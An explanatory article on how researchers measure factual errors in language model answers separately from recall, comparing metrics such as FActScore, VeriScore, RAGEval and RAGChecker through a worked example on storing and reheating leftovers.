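# Measuring factual errors in language model answers separately from recall

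## What can go wrong in an answer, and what gets counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers to almost any question, but some of what they write is wrong. Researchers who test them on longer answers often list the facts that a good answer should contain and measure the share that appears, which is called recall. Recall is a sensible first measure, since an answer that covers little is of little use. But it counts only what the model got right, so getting a fact wrong lowers recall by the same amount as leaving it out. Readers who notice that a fact is missing can look elsewhere, but they have no reason to do so when the answer confidently states something false.

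Counting errors separately requires a careful definition of an error. For example, suppose a model is asked how to store and reheat leftovers safely, and its answer is compared with tips from Purdue Extension, Purdue University's public education service, which say to reheat leftovers to 165°F. An answer that never mentions a reheating temperature commits an omission. An answer that gives the temperature as 140°F contradicts the tips. An answer that recommends reheating leftovers in a slow cooker makes an unsupported addition, because the tips neither support that advice nor rule it out, and checking whether it is true would require another source.

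A model can be good at avoiding one of these faults but not another. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of AI coding assistants, deducts points for omissions and, more heavily, for invented details about a software project or library. OpenAI's o3 was among the best performers overall but still invented something in 10 of its 15 answers. DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 7 but scored lower, mostly because of omissions. Fifteen answers per model are too few for a firm ranking, but they show that a total score may not reveal which fault a model has.

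Scoring omissions and hallucinations separately does not guarantee that each score measures only one kind of error. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, uses a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 for omission and again for hallucination. The instructions define hallucination to include anything "factually incorrect or cannot be verified", so the hallucination score combines contradictions with unsupported additions.

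### Truth about the world and faithfulness to a document

Whether an addition counts as an error depends on the task. Some tasks require factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world, and others require faithfulness, which is agreement with a particular text, such as an article the user wants summarised. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built test cases that distinguish the two. One source article concerns an arrest after an incident in Belfast. If a summary adds that Belfast is a city of the United Kingdom, the addition is true but unfaithful, because the article doesn't say so. Putting Belfast in America would be both unfaithful and false.

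The distinction comes from research on automatic summaries. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark the unfaithful passages in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. A hallucination was *intrinsic* if it misrepresented material in the article and *extrinsic* if it added material that the article lacked. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. For these systems, which date from 2020 or earlier, "not in the document" therefore looks like a fair stand-in for "false". The systems pretrained on large amounts of text had the highest share of true additions, however, and a model with more knowledge will presumably add more that is true, so the stand-in gets worse as models improve. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true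 additions that improved a summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

The field still has not settled on what "hallucination" means. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the word for two types of error: conflicts with world knowledge and departures from the prompt. Alansari and Luqman (2026) do much the same in *HalluScore*, a set of test questions in Arabic. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that this conflates two problems. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in front of it, whether or not the output is true. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is out of date, but it matches what the model learned, so Bang and colleagues count it as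 a factual error and not a hallucination. If a user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the true location, "Paris", counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

One practical argument for this separation is that teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces fabrication but adds nothing to its knowledge, so the two problems need different remedies. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also adopts the separation. It is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that the data includes Wikipedia. Being faithful to old data also doesn't make the outdated answer any more useful to a reader who acts on it.

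In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the word but stating what an answer is checked against. Their example is a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination, and someone who studies general knowledge questions would not. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state what counts as true for the task, what information the model could see, and which source prevails when two conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. An unknown claim doesn't count as a hallucination under this rule, though it does under the mental health study's definition. Liu and colleagues admit that the proposal leaves many choices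 open, since no complete record of the world exists to check open questions against. The demand for disclosure is still useful, because a hallucination figure means little unless its publisher says which fault it covers and what evidence was used to judge it.

### Two lists and the labels on them

Methods for checking longer answers use one or both of two lists. The *reference facts* are the items that a good answer should contain, which papers also call key points, key facts or nuggets. The *statements* are the separate checkable assertions in the model's answer, also known as claims or atomic facts. A *judge*, which may be a person or another language model, labels each item. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses both lists. It splits the model's response and a correct answer into claims and checks each set of claims against the other text.

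Answers are split into pieces of information because whole sentences are too coarse to judge. In *FActScore*, a method for checking biographies, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's output, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A single verdict on a mixed sentence is either too harsh or too lenient.

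A reference fact is *covered* if the answer gives it correctly, *contradicted* if the answer contains something incompatible with it, and *missing* if the answer does not address it. *RAGEval* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses this scheme for systems that retrieve documents before answering, but calls the covered share completeness, the contradicted share hallucination and, somewhat confusingly, the missing share irrelevancy. Each fact gets exactly one label, so the three shares add up to 1.

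The simplest labels for a statement are *supported* and *unsupported*, depending on whether the evidence the judge consults backs it. Many evaluators split the second label into *refuted* and *not enough information*. This three-way scheme comes from fact-checking data. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators turn sentences from Wikipedia into 185,445 short claims, some with the meaning altered. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". The last label was for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle.

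It can be hard to tell whether evidence refutes a claim or doesn't give enough information to judge it. Wikipedia's description of Shakira as a Colombian singer seems to refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", but people can hold two citizenships, so Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough info" unless they found something more explicit. Similarly, in the slow cooker example, Purdue Extension's page names the microwave, the stovetop and the oven as ways to reheat leftovers, and a hasty judge might assume this rules out other methods. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) uses the same scheme with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral, and its automatic checker clearly had trouble with contradictions.

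Merging the two labels loses information. Min and colleagues, who merged them, re-examined 30 statements from the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as not supported by Wikipedia. Thirteen were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. Another 7 made claims that Wikipedia didn't mention, such as a film role that appeared on neither the actress's page nor the film's. The annotators reasoned that Wikipedia would have mentioned such claims if they were true, which is often a good guess but depends on how complete the source is.

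### Recall and factual precision

The basic measures are simple fractions, two over the reference facts and two over the statements:

- recall = covered reference facts ÷ all reference facts
- contradiction rate = contradicted reference facts ÷ all reference facts
- factual precision = supported statements ÷ all statements in the answer
- unsupported rate = unsupported statements ÷ all statements in the answer

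The unsupported rate is 1 minus factual precision, and it includes both statements that the evidence refutes and statements that it neither supports nor refutes. The contradiction rate cannot be calculated from recall alone, because the facts an answer fails to cover may include some it contradicts and others it omits.

Min and colleagues define factual precision relative to a knowledge source C. For an answer with n statements, it is (1/n) × Σ 1[C supports a], the fraction of statements a that C supports. They then average this over the questions the model chose to answer. The definition assumes that whether C supports a statement is beyond dispute, that C does not contradict itself, and that every statement matters equally. The last assumption is the hardest to accept in practical advice, where a wrong reheating temperature can make someone ill but counts no more than a wrong remark about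 the taste of frozen soup.

Factual precision also has a limitation. Min and colleagues point out that a model can raise its score by writing less. An answer on leftovers containing only the correct sentence "Keep your freezer at or below 0°F" would have perfect precision and be nearly useless.

### One answer, counted several ways

Ten facts from Purdue Extension's tips can serve as a reference list for the question about leftovers. The right-hand column shows how an invented but plausible answer does on each fact.

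| Reference fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Throw out perishable food left at room temperature for more than 2 hours | covered |
| In hot weather, reduce this to 1 hour | missing |
| Use shallow containers to cool food faster | covered |
| Keep the refrigerator at 40°F or below | covered |
| Keep the freezer at 0°F or below | covered |
| Label leftovers with the date and the name of the food | missing |
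| Never taste leftovers of doubtful age or safety | missing |
| Keep leftovers in the refrigerator for no more than 3–4 days | covered |
| Freeze what you will not eat within that time | covered |
| Reheat leftovers to 165°F | contradicted |

The answer contains 12 statements. Six match the covered facts, and one gives the reheating temperature as 140°F. The other five are not on the list, so a judge who has only the list cannot tell whether they are true and would need to check other sources. Guidance from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) supports three of them. An older USDA broadcast on food safety warns against the other two, because food in slow cookers and chafing dishes may stay too long at temperatures where bacteria thrive.

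| Statement in the answer | Against the ten facts | After the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Six statements that match covered facts | supported | true |
| Reheat leftovers to 140°F | refuted | false |
| Bacteria multiply quickly between 40°F and 140°F | not enough information | true |
| Frozen leftovers stay safe indefinitely | not enough information | true |
| Frozen leftovers are at their best within six months | not enough information | true |
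| A slow cooker is safe for reheating | not enough information | false |
| A chafing dish is safe for reheating | not enough information | false |

The counts give these figures:

- recall: 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60
- contradiction rate: 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10
- factual precision against the ten facts: 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50
- factual precision after the outside check: 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75
- share of false statements: 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25

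When the answer is checked against only the ten reference facts, the unsupported rate is 0.50, but half of the statements counted as unsupported are true. The contradiction rate undercounts errors. It includes the wrong temperature but not the errors about the slow cooker and the chafing dish, because no reference fact mentions either.

Small changes to the answer show how loosely the measures are related. If the model had left out the reheating temperature, recall would still be 0.60, but the contradiction rate would drop to zero and the share of false statements to 2 in 11, or 0.18. If it had instead left out its three true additions, the answer would be less informative and contain the same three errors, yet precision against the ten facts would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. Precision after the outside check would fall from 0.75 to 0.67, and the share of false statements would rise to 0.33.

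Published definitions of hallucination also give the original answer different scores. Zhu and colleagues' formula gives it a hallucination score of 0.10. Ru and colleagues count only statements that appear neither in the correct answer nor in any document the system retrieved. The same text would then score 0.25 if the system had retrieved the USDA guidance and 0.50 if it had retrieved nothing relevant. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) counts whole outputs, so one false statement makes the answer a hallucination. The answer would score 1, as would an answer in which all 12 statements were false.

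These figures are all calculated correctly, but they differ in the denominator, the evidence used, and whether an open question counts as an error. Published rates for real models differ in the same ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, includes two charts of "hallucination rate". The top 15 models range from 1.8% to 5.4% on one chart, which is based on summaries of news articles given to the models. The other chart shows 26 models ranging from 22% to 94% on difficult questions that test what models know and whether they recognise what they do not know.

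## Counting the reference facts an answer contradicts

A test that already measures recall can count contradictions with little extra work. The judge uses the same list of reference facts and only has to sort the ones the answer fails to cover into those it gets wrong and those it leaves out. Zhu and colleagues built this count into RAGEval in August 2024 and presented it as new, but *K-QA*, a medical test from January 2024, had already used a very similar one. *K-QA* draws on 1,212 questions from users of K Health, an online clinical service, and its "hallucination rate" is the share of reference statements that a model's answer contradicts. However, it measures coverage mainly on the statements that doctors marked as essential and contradictions on all of them, so the two rates have different denominators. RAGEval uses one list for both, which makes the two rates easier to compare.

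### From a reference answer to a rate

The procedure starts with a reference answer to the question. A person or a language model extracts the key points from it. A judge then labels each key point as covered, contradicted or missing, and dividing the count for each label by the number of key points gives the three shares. For an answer A and key points k₁ to kₙ, Zhu and colleagues define:

- Completeness = (1/n) × Σ 1[A covers kᵢ]
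- Hallucination = (1/n) × Σ 1[A contradicts kᵢ]
- Irrelevancy = 1 − Completeness − Hallucination

The expression 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Completeness is therefore recall, and Hallucination is the contradiction rate. The definition of "covers" requires the answer to present the information without contradictions or factual errors, so a key point can't count as both covered and contradicted. If it could, Irrelevancy might be negative.

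The instructions for the judge include an example about a bank. One key point is that the bank's income from wealth management fees fell by 21.6% in the first three quarters, and another is that it plans to upgrade its products and teams. The answer under test puts the fall at 20.7% and describes the plans correctly. The first key point gets the label "Wrong" and the second "Relevant", so completeness and the contradiction rate are both 0.5. An answer claiming that the income had doubled would get the same score, because the size of an error doesn't affect the measure. The judge may use "Wrong" only for a specific factual or logical conflict. If important content is absent, the label is "Irrelevant".

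"Omission rate" would describe the third share better than "irrelevancy", because it counts the reference facts that an answer leaves out. Those facts can be highly relevant, such as the reheating temperature in an answer about leftovers. An answer that covers every reference fact has an irrelevancy of zero, even if it also includes an unrelated history of the refrigerator.

### Two answers with the same recall

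Suppose two answers to the leftovers question cover the same six of Purdue Extension's ten facts: the two-hour limit, the shallow containers, the refrigerator and freezer temperatures, the limit of 3–4 days and the advice to freeze the rest. The first answer omits the other four facts, while the second gets them wrong. The second answer says that the two-hour limit also holds in hot weather, that labels are unnecessary, that a small taste will show whether old food is still good, and that 140°F is hot enough for reheating.

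| Measure | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Contradiction rate | 0 | 0.4 |
| Omission rate | 0.4 | 0 |

Recall doesn't distinguish these answers. It only limits the contradiction rate to between 0 and 1 minus recall. A model with a recall of 0.95 can therefore contradict at most 5% of the facts, but one that covers about two thirds of them could contradict up to about a third.

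Recall can even favour the more dangerous answer. If the second answer gave the right reheating temperature, it would cover seven facts and contradict three. Its recall would then be 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the first answer, even though it still includes the advice to taste doubtful food. The contradiction rate can't replace recall either, because a blank answer contradicts nothing and gets a perfect score of 0.

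### What RAGEval found

Zhu and colleagues used a language model to invent the documents that the tested systems had to search. They began with a template for each kind of document. The template for a criminal judgment, for example, has fields for the court, the defendant, the charges and the sentence. The model filled in the fields and wrote a full document from them. GPT-4o then wrote questions and draft answers, and an extraction step found the passages that supported each answer. Zhu and colleagues added anything the answer lacked and removed anything they found no support for. Finally, a model reduced each answer to its key points, typically 3 to 5.

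The resulting dataset, DragonBall, has 6,711 questions about finance, law and medicine, based on 108 documents in Chinese and 108 in English. About 7.5% of the questions ask for something the documents don't contain. Because the documents are invented, a model is unlikely to know the answers already, so its score depends mostly on how well it finds and uses the text.

The experiments compared nine models, all of them from 2024 or earlier. The figures for four of them, rounded, show the range:

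| Model | Covered, Chinese / English | Contradicted, Chinese / English | Missing, Chinese / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1% / 69.4% | 12.1% / 13.8% | 8.8% / 16.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.4% / 68.4% | 13.1% / 15.7% | 11.5% / 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.3% / 63.6% | 18.3% / 15.1% | 12.5% / 21.3% |
| MiniCPM 2B | 54.6% / 57.9% | 28.8% / 19.5% | 16.6% / 22.6% |

GPT-4o covered the most reference facts and contradicted the fewest in both languages. Models that covered more facts generally contradicted fewer. The two rankings are almost the same in Chinese but match less closely in English. Llama 3 8B's coverage was nearly 5 percentage points lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but it also contradicted slightly fewer facts because it left more out.

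In Chinese, the nine models contradicted between 53% and 63% of the key points they failed to cover, compared with 42% to just under 50% in English. A missed key point was therefore more likely to mean a false statement in Chinese, a difference that recall alone would not show. The reason isn't clear from the experiments, and it could lie in the documents or the judge as easily as in the models.

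Zhu and colleagues also report ROUGE-L and BLEU, two older scores based on how much wording an answer shares with the reference. Baichuan 2 7B scored highest on both in Chinese, yet it contradicted 24% of the key points, more than any other model except MiniCPM 2B. GPT-4o scored far lower on both wording scores. An answer can score well on them and still be wrong if it copies a sentence from the reference but changes a key number.

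A further experiment varied how many passages Llama 3 8B received with each question. In English, going from two passages to eight raised completeness from 51% to 69%, while the contradiction rate fell from 22% to 14% and omissions from 26% to 17%. With too few passages, the model evidently often got facts wrong as well as leaving some out. In Chinese, going from five passages to eight added only 1.9 points of completeness. Most of that gain came from removing errors, since the contradiction rate fell by 1.5 points and omissions by only 0.4, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that passages beyond the first five mainly refine minor details.

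Elsewhere they report only completeness. On English legal documents, Llama 3 8B covered 88–91% of the key points for simple factual questions but only 33–36% for questions that asked for a summary. Without a contradiction rate for each type of question, readers can't tell whether the summaries only left out key points or also made many mistakes.

To check the automatic labels, Zhu and colleagues had three annotators judge the answers to 210 questions. They report a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average scores from the automatic judge and from people differed by less than 4 percentage points on each of the three measures in each language. This supports the averages more than the individual labels, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that sometimes mistakes an absent fact for a contradicted one can still produce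 a plausible average. The remaining gap also matters for comparing models, since six of the nine have English contradiction rates within 2.6 points of one another. Their order is reliable only if the judge is equally lenient or harsh with all of them.

### Research reports and partial adoption

Since 2025 the measure has spread from short answers to long research reports. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), a test for systems that search for material and then write a report, measures both "key point recall" and "key point contradiction". A language model extracts the key points from documents that users engaged with when they looked into the same question. These documents may be wrong or disagree with each other, so some of the contradictions counted may not be errors in the report. For example, if one document says that frozen leftovers keep for three months and another says six, a report that covers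 the first key point may well contradict the second.

*DeepResearch Arena* (2025), which takes its research tasks from academic seminars, also has a judge compare reports with key points, using the labels "supports", "omits" and "contradicts", which are easier to understand than RAGEval's. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) reuses the DragonBall questions to find where errors arise. Its test system splits documents into chunks, retrieves some of them, ranks those again and then writes an answer, and each stage can fail in its own way. A contradiction rate shows only that the final answer is wrong, so developers who want to fix a system also need to know where the error arose.

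Other recent tests still count only the reference facts that appear in an answer. *InsightRAG* (2026), which generates surveys of scientific literature, has a model extract 10 key points from a human-written survey and then checks which of them appear in the generated one. A generated survey that states the opposite of a finding scores no lower on that point than one that omits it.

A report that contradicts a reference point could still get full marks for it under the recall rules in *DR³-Eval* (2026), a test of research reports. The judge gives each point 1, 0.5 or 0, with full marks where a "reasonable semantic connection exists", and prefers false positives when unsure. The rules include no label for contradiction. Suppose the point is "Never taste leftovers of doubtful age or safety" and the report recommends tasting them to check. The two are clearly related in meaning, so a judge applying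 the rule literally could give full marks. Generous matching makes sense if the only aim is to find what is missing, but it makes a separate count of contradictions more necessary, because recall may no longer fall when a report gets a fact wrong.

Some evaluators measure errors separately from recall but don't count how many reference facts an answer contradicts. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged the factuality of responses and also counted how many "must-have" statements each response covered. When the retrieved documents lacked the key content, retrieval lowered the share of these statements that Llama 3.1 covered from 51.3% to 44.8%, and the share that GPT-4o covered from 64.2% to 62.1%. Factuality also declined with retrieval, but the two totals can't show whether the responses omitted the lost must-have statements or contradicted them.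 The difference matters to a doctor because a missing warning about a drug calls for a different remedy than a false assurance that the drug is safe.

### Where the count breaks down

The rate's most serious gap is that it ignores anything outside the reference, which is why the slow cooker advice went uncounted. According to *K-QA*, a good hallucination rate requires a model to make no medically inaccurate statements, but the rate can't show this. Long answers leave plenty of room for such statements. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions about British government services. Without examples to imitate, the models made on average between 5 and 17 more claims per answer than the expected answer contained. Many of these may be true and useful, but a contradiction rate would not measure whether they are.

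A short list of key points also makes the score coarse. A single contradiction gives a rate of 0.33 with three key points and 0.20 with five, and the only lower score possible is 0. Averaging over hundreds of questions gives a smoother score for a model, but the score for each answer is still coarse. If the average weights every question equally, an error also raises it more on a question with fewer key points, even when the errors are equally serious.

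The contradiction rate also depends on how finely the reference answer is split into facts. The leftovers list has separate entries for the refrigerator and freezer temperatures, so an answer that gets the first right and the second wrong covers one fact and contradicts one. If the two were a single entry, the answer would contradict it and get no credit for the refrigerator. Two teams that split the same reference answer differently could report different contradiction rates for the same model, so the published method should include the rule for splitting the text.

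A long answer can both state a fact and contradict it. For example, it might recommend reheating leftovers to 165°F in its opening paragraph, then say in its closing summary that 140°F is enough. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, this fact doesn't count as covered, so the judge should label it contradicted. That seems right for safety advice, because readers may remember only the summary. But an answer that gives the wrong temperature throughout gets the same score, and a judge that stops at the first matching passage will miss the contradiction. Recording both passages would distinguish the two answers, but the scores would no longer sum to 1. Some tests are stricter and give the whole answer zero if it contradicts anything in the reference.

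All of this assumes the reference is right. One of RAGEval's sample questions asks how many times a corrupt tax inspector bent the law for personal gain, and the reference answer is four. The supporting passages describe the scheme in general terms and then list three specific incidents. A reader could reasonably answer three, and the judge would have to label that a contradiction. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that, despite their checks, the models that generate their data can hallucinate.

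References about the real world also go out of date. Majithia and colleagues generated 22,066 questions and expected answers from the text of gov.uk, the British government's website. They expect changes to the site to make the dataset outdated "almost immediately after release" and plan to update it regularly. Their judge labels claims only as supported or not, so a model that gives a new rule loses credit for it. A contradiction label would make the result worse, because the judge would count the new rule as a factual error and accept the old one as correct.

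## Counting the statements that nothing supports

To find errors that no reference fact mentions, such as the advice about slow cookers, an evaluator has to list the statements in the answer and look for evidence on each one. This takes more steps than checking the answer against a list of reference facts, and each step can change the final rate.

Suppose an answer includes the sentence "Frozen leftovers stay safe indefinitely, but they taste best within six months, and nothing beats homemade soup." The evaluator, usually a language model, splits this into three statements and replaces "they" with "frozen leftovers" so that the statement about taste makes sense on its own. It drops the remark about soup because that is an opinion no evidence could settle. It then searches for evidence on the other two statements and labels each as supported or unsupported. After doing the same for the rest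 of the answer, it divides the number of unsupported statements by the total.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues developed FActScore on biographies, which consist largely of specific facts that a judge can look up in Wikipedia. For their main results, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of statements for each biography, one group of human annotators corrected the list, and another compared each statement with Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that estimated a model's score with an error of less than 2%. They ran it on 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

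Human annotators found that Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's statements, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of PerplexityAI's. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. All three systems also did worse later in a biography than at the start, so a test that uses only short answers may overstate their accuracy.

FActScore suits other kinds of text less well. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out that FActScore leaves pronouns in its statements. One statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty reads "His notable film credits include The Game", which a judge can't check without knowing who "his" refers to.

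SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the approach to other subjects in 2024. According to Bang and colleagues, it uses GPT-3.5 for language tasks and replaces the fixed source with Google Search. SAFE also rewrites statements that contain vague references and removes those it labels irrelevant. Song and colleagues found these extra steps slow and expensive, with GPT-4 taking about 35 minutes to process 100 statements one at a time. They also found that the relevance check removed some statements that a judge could have verified.

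Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable statements. Each should describe a single event or state, with any details, such as time or place, that identify it. The extractor is given up to three sentences before the one it is processing and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Three annotators compared the resulting lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in about 93% of 360 judgements. However, they were instructed to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to reduce, and the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check. The result shows that VeriScore's lists are cleaner, but not that its final rates are more accurate.

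Dropping unverifiable text makes sense for stories, where VeriScore found only 3 verifiable statements per 100 sentences. It is riskier for practical questions, because VeriScore's extractor also ignores advice. "Reheat leftovers to 140°F" is an instruction, so the extractor might discard the most dangerous error in the leftovers answer. It would probably keep "A slow cooker is safe for reheating", because that describes a state.

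VeriScore was still in use in May 2026, when *Only Say What You Know*, a paper on making long answers more factual, adopted it as the main measure, with GPT-5 running the steps. The paper therefore uses VeriScore's rules about what counts as a statement, even though the model applying them is much newer.

### Statements that lose a condition

Splitting a text can change its meaning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, give the example of an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the statement "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" without the condition. A judge would then check an unconditional forecast that was not in the answer.

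The VeriFact team had four annotators examine 451 statements that SAFE's extractor had produced from answers to 14 questions, and they found 12.68% of the statements incomplete. About half of these lacked a condition, and 38% referred to something ambiguous. The extractor found an average of 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24. The missed facts were links of cause or time between parts of the text. Such a link can be false even when everything it connects is true. In "The freezer is at 0°F, so leftovers need reheating to 165°F", both figures are correct but the first doesn't explain the second, so a judge who sees only the two halves will find nothing wrong.

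VeriFact starts from SAFE's list and asks three language models to flag incomplete statements and missing links. It accepts a flag from any of them, which produces false alarms but finds 89% of the incomplete statements and 85% of the missing links that people had marked. A model then rewrites the statements or adds new ones. This left 19.2% fewer incomplete statements than the best competing method and cut the number of missing facts by 37%. Despite these gains, many faulty statements evidently remain.

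Adding context can also make a statement less faithful to the original text. *TriQua* (2026) tests whether extracted statements make sense alone and whether the original text implies them. VeriScore did best on the first test but less well on the second, so an evaluator that uses it may penalize a model for something the model didn't write. TriQua instead extracts a short base fact and attaches qualifiers to it. In the gold example, the condition about jewellery could be a qualifier of the price drop, and the whole would count as one statement.

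Other recent methods split answers differently. *ElementCheck* (2026) checks elements within each sentence, so that the result depends less on how a model divides the text. It also aims to limit the resources needed for checking. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) aims to produce statements that suit the model that verifies them. That may make the labels more accurate, but two evaluators with different verifiers could then be counting different statements in the same answer.

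### When the unsupported rate is 1 minus precision

If every statement is either supported or unsupported, the unsupported rate is 1 minus factual precision, so publishing both adds no information beyond publishing one. This holds only if both figures are calculated from the same statements, with the same evidence and the same averaging method.

A third label breaks the relationship. FActScore's annotators could mark a statement as irrelevant to the biography, in which case they didn't check it against Wikipedia. It still counted in the denominator of precision. Leaving out the questions that a model declined to answer, the human labels divide as follows:

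| Model | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 43.4% | 14.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% |

For PerplexityAI, 1 minus precision is 28.5%, but only 12.2% of its statements failed when annotators looked for support. The rest of the 28.5% were irrelevant, since PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its fault rate is about two thirds of ChatGPT's when measured by precision, but well under half of ChatGPT's when only unsupported statements are counted. Irrelevant statements aren't always harmless, though, since some built on an earlier statement that turned out to be unsupported.

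The gap is wider when the third label means that the evidence is inconclusive. Song and colleagues had people check 320 statements against Google results. The results supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. Depending on the definition, the error rate is therefore:

- 45%, if every statement without support counts
- 2.8%, if only contradicted statements count
- 4.9%, if only contradicted statements count and the undecided ones leave the denominator

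Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges them with the undecided statements. This simplifies the score, but almost all the statements it counts as unsupported are undecided. Some were too vague to check, such as one about a "systematic review" of nicotine research that didn't identify the review. For others, no search result confirmed the connection between two parts of the statement. A better search might have settled some of these, so the rate partly measures the search engine. VeriFact keeps "supported", "contradicted" and "undecided" separate, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

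### Checking against both the reference and the passages

The relationship also fails if precision and the unsupported rate use different evidence. RAGChecker does this deliberately. It tests systems that retrieve passages before they answer, and Ru and colleagues check each statement against both the reference answer and the retrieved passages. If N is the number of statements in the response, the main measures are:

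- precision = statements that the reference answer supports ÷ N
- faithfulness = statements that the passages support ÷ N
- self-knowledge = statements that the reference answer supports but no passage does ÷ N
- noise sensitivity = statements that a passage supports but the reference answer does not ÷ N
- hallucination = statements that neither supports ÷ N

Every statement missing from the reference answer is either in a passage or in none, which gives a simple identity:

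1 − precision = noise sensitivity + hallucination

By the same reasoning, 1 − faithfulness = self-knowledge + hallucination. A system that answers from what it learned in training can therefore be unfaithful to its passages and still correct.

RAGChecker splits noise sensitivity into two parts, counting extra statements from relevant passages separately from those from irrelevant passages. A passage is relevant if it supports at least one fact in the reference answer. Taken literally, the formulas would count a statement twice if it appeared in both kinds of passage. The published totals show no sign of double counting, as the parts never add up to noticeably more than 1 minus precision.

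The experiments covered 4,162 questions and eight systems. Four of them pair GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B with BM25, a traditional keyword search, or with E5-Mistral, a newer search method based on meaning:

| System | 1 − precision | From relevant passages | From irrelevant passages | No source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, BM25 | 39.0% | 26.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4, E5-Mistral | 38.0% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
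| Llama 3 70B, BM25 | 40.9% | 30.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, E5-Mistral | 39.4% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Better search barely changed GPT-4's precision. Statements with no source fell by 3 percentage points, but extra statements from relevant passages rose by almost as much. Across all eight systems, statements with no source made up only 8–22% of the shortfall in precision. Most of the other statements that lowered precision matched something in the passages, so telling a model not to invent things would address only a small part of the shortfall.

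Reducing unsupported statements could even make other errors worse. When Ru and colleagues added instructions to stick to the passages, use more of their relevant content and ignore noise, faithfulness rose from 92.2% to 93.6%. But noise sensitivity also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%, and an evaluator who looked only at faithfulness would have missed this.

Ru and colleagues count every statement missing from the reference answer as incorrect, which is too harsh if the reference is incomplete. Suppose a system wrote the 12-statement answer about leftovers after retrieving both Purdue Extension's tips and the USDA guidance. Its precision against the ten reference facts would be 0.50, with noise sensitivity and hallucination at 0.25 each. The three true additions about bacteria and freezing would count as noise, and the three errors would count as hallucination. In Ru and colleagues' experiments,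 GPT-4 wrote many of the reference answers by expanding short extracts, so some of the reported noise is probably also true and useful.

### The choice of evidence

The leftovers answer has an unsupported rate of 0.50 against the reference facts alone and 0.25 after the outside check. The second figure is closer to what a reader wants to know, but it depends on which sources the evaluator checks. A search might return a recipe that recommends reheating food in a slow cooker, and a careless judge would then mark that statement as supported.

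According to Bang and colleagues, live search suits tests of whether an answer is true now, while a fixed source is better for testing whether it departs from what the model learned. Live results also change, which makes tests hard to repeat. The VeriFact team published the web pages it had retrieved for its 1,096 questions so that others can use the same evidence.

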